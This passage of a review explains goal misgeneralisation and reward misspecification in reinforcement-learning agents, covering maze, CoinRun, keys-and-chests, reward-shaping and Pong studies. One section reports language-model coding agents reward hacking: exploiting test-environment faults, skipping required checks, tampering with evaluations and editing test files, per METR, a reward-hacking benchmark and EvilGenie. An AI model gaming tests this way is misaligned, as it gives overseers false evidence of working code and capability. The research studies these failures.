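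The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after controlling for path length. A wall between the agent and the cheese can make the path much longer without changing the straight-line distance. The agent therefore seems to respond partly to cheese that looks close, even when the path to it is long. This is a correlation, but it was mostly consistent across more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese in different regions.

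Mini and colleagues also examined 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. In 11 of these channels, activity was high where the cheese was. They replaced the activity in those 11 channels with activity recorded in another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. They could also steer the agent by raising just one of the 32,768 values at this stage of the network, after which it often headed for the corresponding part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than any of these edits, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they did not find.

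This agent had apparently learned both the intended goal and the proxy, and the maze's layout affected which one it pursued. In CoinRun, by contrast, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that the agent's internal state seemed not to represent the coin at all (*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*). The difference may be due to training, in which the mouse had to locate the cheese within a block of 25 squares, whereas the CoinRun agent could collect every coin without distinguishing it from the background. If the coin is missing from the agent's internal state, CoinRun fits Shah and colleagues' definition less well, since the agent might have to learn to recognise coins before it could pursue them.

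### Colour or shape

The proxies in CoinRun and the cheese maze were a direction and a place. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues tested which of two visible features, colour or shape, an agent would follow. They trained it to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. The training rewards didn't favour either choice, so choosing the gem is an error only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines.

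Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to test whether agents like these favour colour over shape. They first found a flaw in the original objects. The game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it, which made the lines invisible about half the time but the gems only about 20% of the time. The agents may sometimes have chosen the gem because they could not see the line.

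Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colours and built a 5 × 5 maze with no dead ends. They trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several had no preference. But when a green line replaced the red one, many preferred the line.

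The explanation is that computers store pictures as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through the red channel alone or the green channel alone. If it relies on the red channel, the yellow gem stands out and the green line doesn't, so it goes for the gem. If it relies on the green channel, both objects stand out, but only the line has the familiar shape, so it goes for the line. An apparent preference for shape can therefore come from an arbitrary choice of colour channel. This account fits the data only moderately well. An agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, less than Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected.

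They also trained 512 agents with the same procedure to find a white line, then looked for unusual ones. Only one navigated well but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. When training doesn't determine which goal an agent learns, one agent's choice can be a poor guide to another's, even if both perform equally well in training.

### Two goals in sequence

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. Their agents navigated 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object that was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, a diamond, a plus or a ring. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for every other step. Twelve agents each trained on one of the 12 possible objects for 3 million steps. Brown and Young then trained copies of these agents for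 another 3 million steps, each on one of the eight red or black objects, which produced 96 agents with two stages of training. For their predictive model, they added 190 agents that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

Brown and Young measured each agent's preferences by placing it in mazes with two objects and recording which one it reached first. They tested every possible pair of 24 objects for 100 episodes each, including some objects with a colour and shapes that no goal had in training. The agents were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to give each object a single score for each agent. Excluding near-ties, these scores predicted which object the agent would choose in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

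Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, the opposite of the result in the yellow-line maze, but this depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a slight preference for diamonds. Crosses had the strongest effect of all the features and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. These results and those of Ramanauskas and Şimşek give little reason to expect that deep agents follow colour as a general rule, or that they follow shape.

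Agents also kept pursuing features of the first goal after the second stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still pursued blue things and diamonds. In these two-stage runs, only the current goal object was present, so during the second stage the agent never saw a blue diamond or lost anything by approaching one. The result therefore does not necessarily show that the old preference resisted correction.

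When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". If a light already predicts food and the experimenter adds a tone, the animal learns little about the tone because the food is no longer a surprise.

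Brown and Young's model works in much the same way. It gives each feature a value and adds these together to get the value of an object:

value(red cross) = value(red) + value(cross)

The agent is more likely to pursue objects with higher values. Training on an object raises its value towards a target, and more of the increase goes to the object's more salient features, meaning those the agent learns about more readily.

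Suppose the target is 1.4, all features are equally salient and all values start at 0. Training on a red diamond gives red 0.7 and diamond 0.7. A red cross is then already worth 0.7 because it is red, so training on it adds only the remaining 0.7. Half goes to each feature, which leaves red at 1.05 and cross at 0.35. An agent trained only on the red cross would have given cross 0.7. Diamond stays at 0.7 because it is absent from the second stage. Reversing the two stages would leave cross at 0.7 and diamond at 0.35. Brown and Young found that the order did matter when the goals shared a feature.

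The saliences in the real model come from the data and are about 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond. A cross therefore gets about two-thirds of the value of a red cross, and red gets more than half the value of a red diamond, which is consistent with the agents' preferences. The model also allows for similarity between features, so training on diamonds, for example, raises the value of circles.

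The model used 57 settings shared by all 298 agents and correctly predicted the preferred object in about 88% of pairs with a clear preference. Accuracy fell to 79% when episodes in which the agent reached neither object were left out. Both figures come from the data used to fit the model, but its error was almost the same for training histories that Brown and Young had held back. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, the model still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages much better than chance. A version that considered only the last stage was right 77% of the time, clearly worse than the full model's 88%. A version that ignored the order of the stages was right 87% of the time, so the agents' preferences depended heavily on what they had trained on but only a little on the order.

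Brown and Young point out that their model resembles the 1972 Rescorla–Wagner model of Pavlovian conditioning, in which all the cues present on a trial share one prediction error. It also resembles the simulated rat's feature learner, and in these mazes the deep networks behaved roughly as if they had one value per feature. But scores fitted separately to every object described the agents' choices better than sums of feature values did, so the agents learned some things about particular combinations of features. The training never required them to learn a combination, such as approaching red crosses but avoiding other red things and other crosses.

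Each agent had only one random seed. This is a weakness because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found differences between seeds, although the many related training histories partly compensate for it. All the agents used PPO and the same kind of network in the same kind of maze. Brown and Young expect the preference for shape, in particular, to reflect the type of network.

### How often must the cue mislead?

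The obvious remedy is to break the link between cue and reward in some training levels. Langosco and colleagues did this in CoinRun by training agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels. Randomising the coin's position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and randomising it in more levels reduced it further.

The proxy was harder to eliminate in the cheese maze. Each agent trained with the cheese placed at random within a region in the top right corner, and the region was larger for each successive agent. Agents trained with a larger region did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but until the region was quite large, they kept using the corner as a proxy even though it no longer correlated perfectly with the cheese.

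The likely reason is that an agent following the proxy loses very different amounts of reward under the two changes. If the cheese is a few squares from the corner, an agent that heads for the corner ends up close to the cheese and loses only a little time. If the coin is halfway along a CoinRun level, an agent that runs past it can lose the whole reward. The total reward lost over training is what matters, and it depends on how often the proxy fails and how much the agent loses each time.

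### Average reward and worst-case regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) turned this into a formal argument in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Ordinary training tries to maximise the average reward over the training levels. Suppose reaching the cheese earns 1 point, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner and stays there averages 0.99, while an agent that always finds the cheese averages 1. Real training never finds the exact optimum, and if it can stop anywhere within 0.02 of the best possible average, the objective doesn't rule out the agent that ignores the cheese.

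More generally, let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy can reduce the agent's reward, and let ε be how far below the best possible average reward a policy can fall and still be accepted by training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no greater than ε, there is a policy that training would accept and that pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. If such levels make up a share β of those the agent meets after deployment, and pursuing the proxy can lower the reward by more than C in each, this policy's average reward falls short of the best possible by more than β × C. When β is close to 1, the policy can lose nearly all the reward available. They prove only that such a policy exists, and whether training finds it or a better one depends on what the network learns most easily.

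The alternative is to minimise the worst-case regret:

regret = best reward possible on the level − reward the agent gets

An adversary could choose the training levels to maximize the agent's regret. If the agent always goes to the corner, the adversary picks levels with the cheese elsewhere, where the regret is 1. Training then consists mostly of levels where the proxy fails, and the failure that reduced the agent's average reward by 0.01 now loses it all of the reward. The adversary has to maximize regret rather than minimize reward, because otherwise it could keep choosing mazes where walls cut off the cheese, which would teach the agent nothing. The best possible reward in such a maze is 0, so the regret is also 0.

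Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible reward on every mix of levels the adversary could have used. The proof assumes the agent can see the whole level, and the guarantee is somewhat weaker with partial information. In practice, the method also needs training levels that separate the goal from the proxy, and the reward must be correct in those levels. It would therefore not protect a designer who overlooked the unusual cases when writing the reward.

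The experiments used three grid worlds and varied the share of levels that separated the goal from the proxy. The first resembled the original cheese maze. In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the proxy was to go to the dish. This is closer to the lever experiment than CoinRun is, because the cue is itself an object. The third was a more complex game with keys and chests.

With ordinary training, agents in the corner maze and the game with keys kept pursuing the proxy until it was separated from the goal in about 10% of training levels. In the dish maze, separating them in about 1% of levels was enough. The 2% figure from CoinRun therefore can't be treated as a safe threshold for other environments.

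No practical method finds the worst case exactly, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two approximations. The first stored levels on which the agent's regret seemed high and trained on them repeatedly. The second also made small changes to the stored levels. In the corner maze, both methods prevented the failure when only 1% of levels separated the cheese from the corner, and some versions worked with fewer. The version that edited levels and used the exact regret prevented the failure in all three games at every share above zero that they tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. But calculating the exact regret required a separate program that could solve every level, and no such program exists for most real tasks.

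Two kinds of failure remained. First, if levels that separate the goal from the proxy are extremely rare, a method that can only replay levels may never come across one. Editing levels can help if the edits can create such levels, and a version with these edits succeeded even when the original training levels contained none. Second, regret is hard to estimate without a solver. The practical estimate subtracted the agent's current reward on a level from the best reward it had ever earned there. If the agent has never done well on a level, this estimate is low however much reward it is missing. In the game with keys and chests, these underestimates made the level-editing method perform worse than ordinary training.

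### Asking for help and keeping a second hypothesis

Minimax regret cannot help if every available training level has the coin at the end. An alternative is to let the agent ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. Trinh and colleagues tested several rules for deciding when CoinRun agents should ask. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but the rules that relied on the agent's internal state did not prompt it to ask until it had already made mistakes. This would make sense if the internal state does not represent the coin, because those rules could not then detect that the coin was in an unusual place.

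Armstrong and colleagues instead had their agent keep more than one hypothesis about what the reward was for. The agent first trained in the usual way, with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without reward, and recorded images from the first 50 steps of each. An algorithm called ACE compared these images with those from training and produced two candidate rewards. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A "prudent" agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.4% of test levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. In another version, a person looked at one example image for each candidate and picked the correct reward. The agent then trained further on that reward and got the coin in 71.7% of levels.

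The idea addresses the problem directly, since the training data support both rewards, but the evidence for it is not independent. ACE is proprietary, and two of the researchers who tested it, including Armstrong, worked at the company Aligned AI at the time. Their article describes ACE's inputs and outputs but not how it finds the two candidates, so outsiders could not repeat the test from the article alone. The best result also depended on a person's choice, and both versions had access to images from the new levels, unlike the agents in the original CoinRun experiment. Armstrong and colleagues claim in their subtitle to have solved goal misgeneralisation, yet even their best agent missed the coin in 28% of levels. They do not report how often an agent trained from the start with randomly placed coins gets the coin, so readers cannot tell how much of that 28% comes from pursuing the wrong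 goal rather than from ordinary failures such as falling into lava.

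## Do agents collect tokens and intermediate rewards at the expense of the goal?

In CoinRun, the end wall was next to the coin but didn't help the agent get it. Other things, such as keys that open doors, do help, and an agent might keep gathering them after it no longer needs them. Whether this resembles sign-tracking depends on what the agent was rewarded for during training. It may hoard keys even though it was only ever rewarded for opening doors, or it may hoard them because the designer gave it a point for each key, hoping to speed up learning. The two agents might look identical on video, but the second is collecting keys because it was directly rewarded for doing so.

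### More keys than chests

Langosco and colleagues studied tokens that earn no reward themselves, using a maze game called Keys and Chests. The agent picks up keys by walking over them and uses up one key to open each chest it reaches. It earns a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for keys. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but the test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

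In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. The extra keys earned nothing, and fetching them delayed the chest, which lowered the agent's discounted return. The game shows the inventory of keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those keys, leaving chests unopened.

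These two failures reduce the agent's discounted reward by very different amounts. The agent trained with a discount of 0.999 per step, so a 50-step detour lowers the discounted value of the last chest by only about 5%. An agent that spends the episode chasing the keys on display gets no reward from that chest. Langosco and colleagues report that the agent earned much less in the test levels than in the training levels, but they don't separate the two failures, and the levels also differed in other ways.

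They describe the agent as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. One reason they suggest is that collecting keys gives more frequent feedback than opening chests. This is only partly convincing, because each opened chest uses up a key, so in training the agent could not have collected many more keys than it opened chests. A simpler reason is that keys were scarce in training and limited how many chests the agent could open. Valuing keys highly was therefore correct in training and became wrong only when keys were plentiful.

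Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game for their work on minimax regret. They defined this proxy as a reward for keys as well as chests, but never trained an agent on it. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that maximised the proxy would behave much like one that maximised reward for chests alone, except that it would fetch some keys a little too early. In most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, it would make long detours to fetch every key it could reach.

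The obvious animal comparison is the Brelands' raccoon, which rubbed its coins together instead of dropping them into the box for food.

| | Raccoon | Keys and Chests agent |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Coin | Key |
| Does the token itself bring reward? | No | No |
| Does the learner need the token to get the reward? | Yes | Yes |
| Useless behaviour | Rubbing and dipping coins it already has | Fetching keys it cannot use |
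| What had changed? | It had two coins instead of one | Keys outnumbered chests |
| Was it still learning? | Yes, and the rubbing got worse | No |

The raccoon had trouble letting go of the coins, while the agent gives up a key automatically whenever it touches a chest. The raccoon also handled the coins much as it would handle food, whereas the agent has no special way of handling rewards that it could transfer to keys.

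The last row matters most because the raccoon had every chance to learn that rubbing delayed its food, while the agent met spare keys only after its learning had stopped. The agent may just be repeating a habit that was useful in training but isn't useful in the new setting. More varied training might correct this, as it largely did in CoinRun once the coin's position varied in a small share of the training levels.

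### Paying for progress

An agent that earns a reward only at the end of a task may wander for a long time before it earns anything. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called shaping after the step-by-step method animal trainers use.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their account of what went wrong. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent whenever it headed towards the goal but didn't penalise it for heading away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting reward whenever it headed towards the goal and losing nothing on the rest of the circle.

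OpenAI's 2016 blog post *Faulty reward functions* describes a better-known case. In the computer game CoastRunners, players race boats but score points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing round the course. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Their agent found an isolated lagoon and, according to DeepMind (2020), circled there, repeatedly hitting the same targets.

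Both are cases of reward misspecification. The agents were good at getting the reward their designers had given them, which for the boat was the game's own score.

### A bonus that the agent cannot farm

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add bonuses without creating such loops. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives this bonus on top of the ordinary reward:

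bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the usual discount. The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and has to pay when it moves to a less promising one.

Suppose a track has three places, A, B and C, with a goal beyond C. From A the agent can go only to B, and from B only to C. At C it can go on to the goal, which gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode, or turn back to A. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and no bonus, going straight from A to the goal has a return of 0.81 × 5 = 4.05, and circling forever has a return of 0.

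Now add a naive bonus of +1 for every move that brings the agent closer to the goal, with no penalty for turning back:

straight to the goal = 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × (5 + 1) = 6.76

one lap = 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 0 = 1.9

Each lap takes three steps, so each is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 times as much as the one before. Circling forever is worth 1.9 / (1 − 0.729), or about 7.01. That is more than 6.76, so an agent that maximises its reward will never finish.

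For the potential-based bonus, let Φ be 0 at A, 1 at B and 2 at C, and 0 at the goal because the episode ends there. The bonuses are then:

- A to B: 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9
- B to C: 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8
- C back to A: 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2
- C to the goal: 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2

one lap = 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × (−2) = 0

straight to the goal = 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × (5 − 2) = 4.05

Circling once again earns no net reward, and the direct route earns exactly what it did without a bonus. Subtracting 2 when the agent reaches the goal cancels the bonuses it received earlier. The agent also loses those bonuses if it turns back.

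The same cancellation happens on any route. The potential of each place the agent passes through enters the total once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure, and the discounts match. Only the potential of the starting state remains, so that for every state and action:

Q with the bonus = Q without the bonus − Φ(state)

Φ(state) is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it doesn't change the ranking of actions. Ng and colleagues proved that the same policies are optimal with and without the bonus. Klassen adds that the bonus also preserves near-optimal policies, which matters because real training rarely finds the optimum.

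The bonus can still help the agent learn faster. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state, since the agent would then see the consequences of each move immediately. But a designer who knew those values would not need to train an agent, so in practice designers use a rough estimate. Ng and colleagues tried this in a grid where the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. Their estimate rose with each flag the agent had already picked up, so the agent got credit for every flag but had no reason to prefer flags to the goal. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with such bonuses makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without them that starts with higher state-action values in the promising states. The agent can then revise those initial values through experience.

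With this remedy, the designer still has to supply a correct reward for the goal itself, as the boat race illustrates. DeepMind describes the boat's targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based, but CoastRunners also did not directly reward progress round the course. If a designer replaced the points for targets with a potential-based bonus and added nothing else, circling and finishing would be equally good under the new reward.

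### When people reward the means

Bonuses and goals are harder to keep apart when the reward comes from human judgements. In a common method, people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a program infers a reward from their choices. Someone may prefer a clip in which the agent walks towards a treasure because they expect it to get there, but the program infers a reward for the walking itself.

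*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state example to show how much damage this can do. The agent is usually in a common state, where the reward is 0, and on each step it has a small chance ε of moving to an intermediate state. The reward there is −1 per step, and the agent can either stay or go to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state.

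Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. A full round then takes about 102 steps, nearly all of them spent waiting, and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the inferred reward is correct except that it assigns 5 to the intermediate state, because people recognise that state as a good sign. Under the inferred reward, a full round earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there permanently, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

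The task is so sensitive because the agent cannot return to the goal often and can stay for any length of time in a state that merely leads to the goal. Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for the three-state example, but they point to a case with both features from a 2018 study by Ibarz and co-workers. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. With a reward learned from human feedback, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely.

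This case is closer to the lever experiment than the boat is. The top of the ladder predicts success, and the agent stays there instead of going on. But the people's choices, and the program that interpreted them, had put the ladder's value into the reward itself, and the agent maximised that reward correctly. It stayed because it received the reward again on every step. The same numbers would have been harmless as potentials, since an agent earns nothing by standing still in a state with a high potential.

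### Passing the test instead of doing the task

For language models that write software, the usual intermediate measure is a set of unit tests, small programs that check automatically whether code gives the right output. The tests are meant to indicate that the software works, but the model is rewarded for passing them. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the recent growth of reinforcement learning for code to unit tests, and warns that models can exploit rewards based on such tests unless designers build them carefully.

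Cheating can make it hard to tell how capable a model is. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes in half of its attempts. METR counted it as cheating when the model improved its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up.

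When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, which is its standard practice, it estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but the interval widened to between 13 and 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR does not regard any of these estimates as a robust measurement. It doubts that the model was far ahead of others, partly because of the model's scores on other benchmarks, so the highest estimate probably reflects the model's success in getting tasks marked as passed more than its ability to do the work.

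METR's evaluation was not designed to find out why the model cheated, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect the rate of cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives a more controlled comparison. Its multi-step tasks let a model take improper shortcuts, such as skipping a required check or tampering with the evaluation. Across 13 models from four companies, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most useful comparison is between R1-Zero and its sibling DeepSeek-V3, which had a rate of only 0.6%. R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, so the gap fits the idea that models learn to seek scores when training rewards high scores, though this evidence comes from only one pair of models.

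Small changes that closed off shortcuts cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, without reducing the models' success at the tasks. This implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. But models that rarely cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, so a low exploit rate on easy tasks may mean only that the models could complete them without cheating.

Coding products show similar behaviour. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment that made cheating easy. It found explicit reward hacking in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and what it calls misaligned behaviour in those two and Google's Gemini CLI. Reward hacking here means that the agent went for the score without solving the problem. The paper looked for it using extra tests the agents had not seen, a check for edited test files, and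 a language model as judge. The judge was very good at spotting clear cases, while the extra tests added little. Because the environment was built to tempt agents, these results are a poor guide to how often they cheat in ordinary use.

### Why pursuing a paid proxy is not sign-tracking

A sign-tracking rat bites a lever although biting has never earned it a pellet, whereas the boat hits targets because each hit earns points. If the game stopped awarding points for targets and training continued, there would be no reason to expect the boat to keep circling. Some of the pigeons, by contrast, kept pecking through hundreds of trials in which each peck lost them food. The boat's score and an ordinary learning rule are enough to explain its behavior.

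Langosco and colleagues distinguish these cases by how well the agent scores on the training reward. If the reward is misspecified, the agent scores highly despite behaving in an unintended way, as the boat and the agent on the ladder do. An agent that has misgeneralised its goal, such as the one that chases the keys on display, scores poorly.

Language models are harder to classify, because outsiders seldom know exactly what a company's training rewarded. If training sometimes rewarded cheating, a model that cheats in METR's tests is repeating rewarded behaviour. If the training checks caught every attempt, the cheating would need another explanation, perhaps goal misgeneralisation. Even then, it would not look much like sign-tracking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models cheated more when the honest route was hard, whereas a rat's attraction to the lever does not depend on the tray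 being hard to reach. In 72% of the exploits the paper recorded, the model had also written out an explicit rationale for its shortcut. Written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to what drives a model, but both findings fit instrumental behaviour, in which a system chooses a shortcut for its results.

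## Do agents act on cues that merely accompany the right moment to act?

A cue can control what an agent does without attracting it. A driver uses the brake lights on the car ahead to decide when to slow their own car, but doesn't try to reach the lights. The sign-tracking rat, by contrast, goes to the lever and bites it. In the cases below, the agent uses a cue to decide how to act on something else, such as where to move a paddle or whether to search the web.

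Acting on a cue is also easier to explain than approaching it. In the feature model, the simulated rat goes to the lever because the lever itself has a learned value. An agent can act on a cue without valuing it, because it only needs state-action values in which, say, moving up is worth more when the cue is near the top of the screen. An ordinary learner can acquire those. The omission test makes little sense for an agent that never touches the cue, so experimenters instead hide the cue, change how it behaves or add it where it is irrelevant, and keep the rest of the task the same.

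### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In the video game Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen to return a ball, and scores when the other player misses. The game goes to 21 points, so an agent's score (its own points minus its opponent's) can range from −21 to 21. The computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle over 100,000 recorded frames of play.

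An agent playing Pong can therefore return the ball by watching the opponent's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues found that trained agents do this. Nobody seems to have noticed it before, although Pong belongs to the field's most widely used set of test games. When they hid the opponent but let it go on playing as usual, the agents' scores fell to about the level of random play, even though the ball was still visible and moved as before.

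A second test leaves the opponent visible but makes its position uninformative. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) altered the game's memory so that the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. An agent trained with PPO on the normal game scored 16.0 in that game and −12.6 against this "lazy" opponent. An agent trained on the altered game scored 18.1, so the new version is not hard to learn.

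The few people who played both versions scored −13.7 and −12.2. The change hardly affected them, but they played both versions poorly, and the agent that had lost its cue did about as well. The agent also did better than random play, which scored about −20, so it may have made some use of the ball.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran the same test on agents trained with six different algorithms. Five agents scored at least 18 points lower against the lazy opponent. The PPO agent fell from 18 to −15, and an agent trained with DQN, a method that learns state-action values directly, fell from 19 to −15. The sixth agent, trained with IMPALA, went from 9 to 6, a change that could be due to chance. Blüml and colleagues suggest that features of IMPALA's training method prevent a larger drop, but they did not test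 this.

They also tried simplified versions of 14 other Atari games. Simplifying is a sensible precaution, because an agent may do worse in a harder game just because of the difficulty. People improved on 13 of the 15 games, while most agents did much worse on most of them. Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents consistently rely on shortcuts, but a lower score doesn't always mean that an agent has lost a cue. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey but can earn more points by punching monkeys. The PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0 in the simplified version because removing the monkeys took away its source of points. Pong is better evidence, because the ball and the way to score stayed the same.

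### Finding the dependence and removing it

Researchers often inspect a game-playing network with an importance map, which highlights the parts of the picture that most affect the network's choice of action. For Pong agents, these maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. A good player might well watch all three, but the maps do not show what the agent uses each object for.

Delfosse and colleagues found the dependence with a concept bottleneck, a design that makes an agent base every decision on quantities a person can read. Their agent first turns the picture into a list of objects with properties such as position. It then computes relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between its paddle and the ball, and chooses an action from these alone. After training, the researchers converted the part that chooses actions into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions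 about named quantities. In Pong, the tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball, possibly because the ball flickers on the screen, which makes the opponent's paddle a steadier guide to the ball's height.

Deleting the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the agent fixed the problem. The new agent could still play when the opponent was hidden. In the normal game it averaged 17.5, compared with 17.2 for the agent that could use the opponent's position, so the shortcut had brought no lasting advantage in score. Adding a small reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also produced agents that did not depend on the opponent.

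Both remedies require someone to know which object is misleading. The bottleneck makes that object easier to identify, but it does not break the correlation by itself. Blüml and colleagues found that agents given objects instead of raw pictures coped well with changes of colour but often failed when the objects' behaviour changed. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues explain why in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025). The opponent's paddle is level with the ball whether the agent receives pixels or a list of coordinates, so changing the input format does not remove the correlation.

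In their own causal account, the ball's position determines both where the opponent moves and where the agent ought to move, but the opponent's position has no direct effect on where the agent ought to move. Watching ordinary games hardly shows which position matters, because the ball and the paddle nearly always line up. Interventions do show it, because the ball keeps flying if someone holds the opponent's paddle still, but the paddle follows if someone moves the ball. An agent that chose its actions using a model of these causes would still go to the ball when the opponent stopped.

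Dillies and colleagues built a program called COMET to extract such a model. It takes a recording of play, about 8,000 steps in their test, and searches for simple equations that predict how each relevant value in the game's memory changes. It correctly recovered the ball's horizontal and vertical speed. But for the opponent's paddle, it chose the incorrect rule that the paddle moves at the ball's vertical speed. The real rule, which compares the paddle's position with the ball's, is more complicated, and the simpler one fits the vast majority of steps.

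COMET, a program designed to find causes, had made much the same mistake as the agents. Dillies and colleagues propose letting it change values in memory and observe the effects, or having a language model pick the more sensible rule. They had not yet implemented either idea or trained an agent on the extracted model. Causal models have so far helped explain the failure in Pong, but a person fixed it by deleting the opponent.

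### A correlation of the agent's own making

In Pong, the game's programmers created the correlation by making the opponent follow the ball. An agent can also create a correlation through its own behavior, which *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls policy confounding. If an agent always follows the same route, its location becomes correlated with other facts, and it may then rely on location instead of checking those facts.

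One example is a small maze with two goals at the far end, one green and one purple. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal. Reaching the goal of the same colour earns 1 point, reaching the other loses 1, and every step loses 0.1. The agent always knows where it is, but it sees the signal only at the start, so it seems to need to remember the colour all the way to the goal.

Suppose the two signals are equally likely. An agent that wanders at random learns nothing about the signal from its location, and the green goal brings it 1 point half the time and −1 the other half. Now suppose it has learned the shortest routes, going up straight away after a green signal and down after a purple one. Whenever it is in the upper row, the signal must have been green. The average reward for entering the green goal therefore depends on how the agent got there:

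by its usual route = 1

placed there regardless of the signal = ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0

Policy confounding is this kind of gap between what the agent observes under its own policy and what would happen if something else put it in the same place. The agent can forget the signal without losing reward as long as it keeps to its routes.

Suau and colleagues trained agents in this maze and tested them in a version with ice in the middle, which made them slide between the upper and lower rows. An agent that relies only on location sees green, goes up, slides down and continues to the purple goal. With PPO, performance on the ice improved at first, then began to fall as the agents settled on particular routes, while performance in the ordinary maze stayed good.

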